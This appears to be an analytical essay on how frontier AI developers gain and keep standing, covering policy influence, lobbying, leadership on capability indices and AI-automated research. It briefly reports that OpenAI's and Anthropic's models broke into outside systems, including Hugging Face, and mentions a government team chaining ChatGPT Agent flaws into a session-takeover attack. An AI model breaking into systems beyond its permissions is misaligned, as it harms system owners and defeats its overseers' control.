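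Developers can create their own role in policy discussions. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety research and advises governments. They limited membership to companies that build frontier models, so they helped decide who counted as a frontier developer. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The European Union gave outsiders a larger role. Independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Meta must still comply with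 the act and demonstrate its compliance another way.

The safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework with risk thresholds and matching safeguards, much like the frameworks developers had already published. This is probably the developers' clearest influence on the outcome, and it came from their earlier example as well as the workshops. Meta's refusal to sign didn't remove the requirement for the companies that did.

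Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary AI safety accord that President Trump presented on 29 September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Nvidia's presence suggests that a company can join such an accord by supplying compute, even if it is not best known for its models. The accord contains no government regulation, so the signatories gave up little. NPR reports that evaluators still have a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

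In 2024 Anthropic influenced the text of a California bill that never became law. Legislators changed SB 1047, which would have made large developers test for catastrophic risks, after Anthropic sent them detailed objections. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. The companies may not have persuaded him, since several members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder transparency law that Anthropic supported.

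### Capture or expertise?

Regulatory capture means an industry bends public rules toward its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies do. Officials who recognise this ask experts, many of whom work for the companies the rules would bind.

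Critics disagree about what a captured policy would look like. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing capture through "fear-mongering". In his view, Anthropic exaggerates danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe in the danger. But their sincerity doesn't settle whether Anthropic is pursuing capture, because a company can benefit from a rule it believes is necessary.

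Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academics. Seven mentioned what the study calls cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire. This is the closest evidence that standing itself affects policy, but it consists of experts' impressions and doesn't show that any particular rule changed.

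Anthropic's proposals only partly fit Sacks's theory. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's call in June 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency that could block dangerous models. If such testing had a fixed cost, it would burden small companies more. At $10 million, for example, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on testing, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015 per cent at its third-quarter pace. But Anthropic has favoured exempting smaller companies, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

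*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether technology companies usually want such barriers, arguing that they have rarely lobbied for them in recent decades. It also argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would try to sway a central AI regulator, which is a reason to distrust the regulator and does little to ease fears of capture.

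Research on other industries offers better evidence about outcomes. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 rules proposed by American agencies. The agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This may be because businesses sent more useful technical comments. That would support the AI developers' claim that governments need their knowledge, but the developers would still have an advantage over groups that can't afford such work.

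A government can also acquire expertise of its own. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own staff had missed. The team combined them into an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control a user's session. But the cooperation was voluntary, and the team used early access that OpenAI had granted.

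Officials may not always know whose advice they are getting. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president for AI research. The article later acknowledged that some authors had further affiliations, but did not name them. This doesn't make its advice wrong, but readers might have weighed it differently had they known.

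In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that debates about safety and regulation work as decoys, drawing attention away from who owns and finances the infrastructure. They rightly point out that a dominant company can gain from removing rules as well as from adding them. But they also hold that critics who take up the industry's chosen subjects help it, whatever those critics intend. It is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim.

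### Lobbying and election money

AI developers' lobbying budgets don't match their standing in the field. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million lobbying the American federal government, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. Meta's total also covers many issues besides AI, such as privacy and advertising, so the gap in spending on AI alone is smaller.

Developers' public proposals can also differ from their private requests. In 2022, before it called for an international agency, OpenAI told European officials in a document that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. *Time* published the document in June 2023 and noted that the draft law the European Parliament had just approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced it.

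AI companies and investors have funded political groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a pro-industry group, and Meta has created political groups of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future started with about five times as much.

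There is little proof that such spending decides elections. Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a group financed by cryptocurrency companies. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, the evidence that Fairshake changed election results is weak, and its influence came largely from marketing. Such spending may still affect policy, because a legislator who believes it threatens her seat may change her vote even if no advertisement ever runs against her.

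Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the ban's supporters part of what they had failed to get from Congress.

Anthropic's position later became less clear. According to thezvi, a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. thezvi also reports that Amodei opposed broad replacement of state laws in his November essay.

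A company can lose standing among officials by being inconsistent. Curi reports that policymakers are frustrated with developers that oppose a proposal and later support a similar one. A person close to the administration told her that OpenAI no longer leads on policy because its researchers had "neutered" it, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

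Anthropic's high standing among researchers and customers in early 2026 did not protect it from the US Defense Department. The department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and it was using Claude on its classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use of AI.

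Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. It would not allow Claude to be used for either. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not kept up with what AI surveillance could do. The department replied that it did not intend to do either, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military carried out.

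On 27 February, the deadline Hegseth had set, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to replace it. Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism. Goldman reports that Amodei called OpenAI's account "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

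Emerson's theory explains much of the result. The department had other suppliers, so it could threaten to leave, and it could use the law to discourage military contractors from working with Anthropic. It still depended somewhat on the company. Goldman cites a *Washington Post* report that the military was using a targeting system containing Claude in Iran during the dispute. That gave officials a reason to allow time for a replacement, but it did not make them accept Anthropic's terms.

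Anthropic gained standing elsewhere. Its Claude app topped Apple's US download ranking within days, and employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters supporting its position. But its rivals did not refuse the military's business in sympathy. When a powerful customer opposes a leader's position, the leader's example may persuade competitors to copy its language but still keep the contract.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. So the courts could give Anthropic some protection that its reputation had not.

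Curi reports that Anthropic's own researchers also complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If Anthropic had conceded enough to satisfy Hegseth, it might have lost the trust of researchers who would be harder to replace than a $200 million contract.

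## How long does a leading position last?

A developer can lose first place within weeks and still belong to the leading group for years. A thousand chips may also train a much better model than they did a year ago without improving the developer's standing, because rivals have improved just as fast. Claims about how long leading positions last often confuse holding first place, staying in the leading group, and how much a developer can do with its resources.

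### Days in the lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, puts models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. A model with index value C should score about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise near that difficulty. The index can therefore compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

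OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the early summer of 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Yet every leading model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Most changes also happened within OpenAI, when a new model overtook an older one. The table follows the lead from September 2024, using Epoch AI's record-holders up to mid-2025 and then scores from a longer list that Epoch AI published in July 2026.

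| Period | Developer in the lead | Record-holding models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 to 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 200 |
| To 16 April 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| To 18 November 2025 | OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| To 11 December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| To 9 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
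| To 1 September 2026 | OpenAI or Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 |
| To 3 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 |

There were eleven changes of lead between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro, and only four of them moved the lead to another company.

It is unclear which model led in the summer of 2026 because Epoch AI revised its scores. In June it gave Fable 5 a score of 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, according to ProPakistani. Epoch's later list reverses the order, with 161.0 for Fable 5 and 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model's margin of error runs from about 158 to about 170, so neither order means much. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress, and a small revision can erase it.

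Over these 721 days, OpenAI led for between 83 and 94 per cent of the time, Google for 5 per cent, and Anthropic for between less than 1 and 12 per cent. The starting date affects the result, because two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held the lead earlier in 2024. If the count started at the end of February 2024, and Anthropic were credited with every day until o1-mini came out and every disputed day after that, OpenAI would still have led for 65 per cent of the time.

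Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September with 166 points, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. By late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

### Who belongs to the leading group?

A developer's distance from the frontier can be measured in points or in time. The table shows each developer's best model on Epoch AI's list in mid-June 2026. It also shows how long before that model's release another model first reached the same score.

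| Developer | Best model | Score | Delay behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 161.0 | None or 7 weeks, depending on the revision |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 152.7 | 7 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.4 | 5 months |
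| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (open-weight) | 149.7 | 8 to 9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 148.9 | At least 8 months |

Google's score that June was much closer to Meta's than to OpenAI's. But its best model dated from February and was within two weeks of the frontier at release. A few months later, Google's Gemini 4 models led another index. So a snapshot of scores partly reflects who has released a model lately, and how far a developer's models trail the frontier at release is a better guide to whether it belongs to the group.

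By that measure, membership of the leading group does change, but more slowly than the lead. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3, which was three months old. By the following April, xAI had fallen at least eight months behind, despite owning one of the world's largest data centres. Meta, by contrast, gained ground.

The best open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the frontier, and the gap did not clearly narrow between December 2025 and June 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind in December, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind in April. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it scored just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old. Epoch AI finds a similar gap for Chinese models in general, which have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

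### What one index hides

A single number doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee reports that Astra led Epoch AI's separate index for mathematics with 170 points, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Software engineering may matter more commercially. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Meanwhile, OpenAI was in the lead on most days, so days in the lead are a poor guide to commercial growth.

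Which model leads also depends on the index. In September, when Astra led Epoch AI's index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 first. In November, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and law, but found it weak at software engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each have claimed to lead at some point that autumn by choosing the right test.

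Safeguards also complicate the scores. Fable 5 refuses some requests or passes them to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Evaluators have to decide whether to measure the model or the product customers get. No public index covers the models companies keep for themselves.

A high rank doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

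### Barriers and leaks

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) argues that a leading position can last if it rests on assets that newcomers can't easily obtain. The paper uses a theory that the economist David Teece proposed in 1986. Teece asked whether an innovator can keep its knowledge to itself, and whether profiting from that knowledge requires complementary assets, such as factories, distribution or a trusted brand. If a few companies control those assets, they can stay ahead even after the knowledge spreads. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, for example, still dominate synthetic insulin more than two decades after their formulation patents expired.

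Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected patents to protect AI models poorly and engineers who changed jobs to gradually spread companies' secrets. But they listed six complementary assets that could keep newcomers out: computing infrastructure, the capacity to serve users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. They predicted that a few companies would control the most general models and that newcomers would mostly build applications on top of them, as they do for smartphones. They saw one way this might not happen: a "rogue" technology giant, perhaps Meta, might give its models away to weaken rivals or attract talent.

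In a Google memo that leaked in May 2023, by contrast, the author argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because outsiders could improve open models at ever lower cost. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers and through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. If enough knowledge spreads in these ways, open-weight models should catch up with the leading models sooner, and newcomers should start to take the lead.

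Both predictions were partly right. As Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expected, a few companies hold all the records. But newcomers did more than build applications. By 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI, all founded in 2023, were training models only months behind the frontier. Developers could rent some of the listed assets, as Anthropic did with compute. Amazon and Microsoft had most of the listed assets but never set a record. Meta gave up the role of the rogue giant when it kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself. The strongest open-weight models on Epoch AI's list come from Chinese companies.

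The memo was right that the cost of a given level of capability would fall. DeepSeek's V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score in April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5's release, with about a seventh of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Grok 4 half a year later, with about a hundredth of the compute. These ratios are rough. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the later developers may have trained partly on other companies' outputs. Still, developers can clearly get much more capability from the same amount of compute than before, though not a better rank, because the leaders have benefited from better methods too.

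The barriers thus seem to protect the leading group, while the leaks keep followers close behind. A developer that learns mainly from what leaders have released will always be somewhat late. Whether that matters depends on the customer. A seven-month-old model may be good enough to summarise letters, but a company trying to find security flaws before criminals do may pay a lot for the newest one.

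The effect of losing researchers is harder to assess. Google lost Shazeer and Jumper in June 2026, yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Google's Gemini 4 models had set the frontier by autumn. That could mean Google didn't need them, or that they had already contributed to Gemini 4 before they left. Models that Google starts training after their departure will be a better test.

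### Does reputation outlast performance?

If a developer's status outlasts its technical lead, people should go on admiring it, joining it and buying from it after its models fall behind. Podolny's work gives a reason to expect this, because news of a change in quality takes time to spread. Google and Meta both fell behind and recovered.

In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's research record did little to reassure investors. Its scientific reputation lasted better, helped by AlphaFold. Two years later, when Google had the best model, recognition came quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on both Epoch AI's index and Arena soon after its release.

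Meta's reputation fell within weeks of the Llama 4 release in April 2025. Seventeen months later, Artificial Analysis ranked it third among AI laboratories.

In both cases, reputation among people who test models followed performance quite closely. But Google and Meta could keep paying for chips and researchers through years of disappointing models because advertising kept bringing in revenue. Inflection AI had no such income. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired most of its staff. The examples of Google and Meta therefore make recovery look easier than it is, since companies that can't afford to recover tend to disappear.

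Reputation may last longer among people who don't compare models. Hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT after GPT-4 lost its lead, and many probably never learned that it had. But they may also have stayed out of habit, because of their saved conversations, or because OpenAI soon offered newer models.

### Did the Hugging Face attack damage OpenAI's standing?

Customers, recruits and officials had an obvious reason to trust OpenAI less after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Zuckerberg assumes that customers punish developers for such failures when he argues against an industry slowdown.

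OpenAI's revenue shows little sign of that. Its finance chief put annualised revenue above $20 billion for 2025, and in October 2026 the company reportedly told investors it was $50 billion. If so, revenue was growing about threefold a year, near the bottom of the range Todd found before the incident, which might indicate a slight slowdown. But Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in September, which would mean faster growth than before. The growth rate is therefore uncertain, but either figure would be a large increase.

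Users could have left while the remaining customers spent more. OpenAI announces ChatGPT's user numbers only occasionally, so outsiders would have trouble seeing a dip of a few weeks.

Recruitment provides even less evidence. Shazeer joined OpenAI the month before the attack and Metz left for Meta the month after it, but well-known researchers were changing employers all year. The numbers of candidates who rejected OpenAI's offers before and after July would be much more informative, but only OpenAI has them.

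OpenAI's clearest setback was political. It had to accept closer outside scrutiny, and California's attorney general sued it over its safety culture in November. The White House still treated it as a partner and included it in the September accord. The company also lost time. At the index's usual pace, a two-week pause in training sets a developer back about half a point, which could decide who leads when two models are nearly level.

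Customers may have reacted mildly because no other developer was obviously safer. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, yet its share offering set a record in November. Such an attack also shows how capable a model is, which might impress some of the people it frightens. The comparison would be fairer if only one leading developer had had an incident like this.

### When models do the research

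Automated research could change what compute and talent are worth. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised this work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of the work.

Outside evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to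 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed around 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in the private version of that document. Anthropic appears to have played down the acceleration that summer, which makes it less likely that the company was only boasting.

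There is also evidence against a large acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of public models has risen in a straight line since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the speed-up is clearest when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic credited the identifiable gains behind its Mythos Preview model to human research rather than AI assistance in the spring. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

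Staff impressions add little evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and framing.

Faster coding speeds up research only until something else becomes the bottleneck, a point Kwa has made about Anthropic's figures. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code. If AI makes her eight times as fast at it and nothing else changes, her output rises by 78 per cent, and even instant coding would only double it.

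The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This evidence makes some acceleration likely, but its size is much less certain.

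If AI systems can do research, compute could replace some talent, because a developer could get more research done by renting chips instead of recruiting people. But the best researchers might first become more valuable. For example, a developer might have enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year but only enough staff to run 200. If 10% of an ordinary researcher's ideas work and 15% of an outstanding researcher's do, choosing the outstanding researcher's ideas brings 30 successes a year instead of 20. If AI ran the experiments, the developer could do all 1,000, and the outstanding researcher's advantage would grow from 10 successes to 50. The developer would no longer need the people who only ran experiments. If models later learned to choose ideas as well as the outstanding researcher does, her advantage would disappear too, and the number of chips would matter most.

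Anthropic seems to be at an intermediate stage of this example. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Automation could also make leads longer or shorter. At 14 points a year, a three-point lead is about 11 weeks of progress. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows by 14 points a year and rivals may never close it. If everyone doubles their speed, a rival can make up the same three points in under six weeks. A developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers has a better chance of pulling away, because rivals can't rent the model or copy its answers. In late November, though, Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI's newest model second, behind Anthropic's.

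Researchers would feel the change before it appeared in the rankings, because a threat to leave gives a researcher less bargaining power if a model can do her work.
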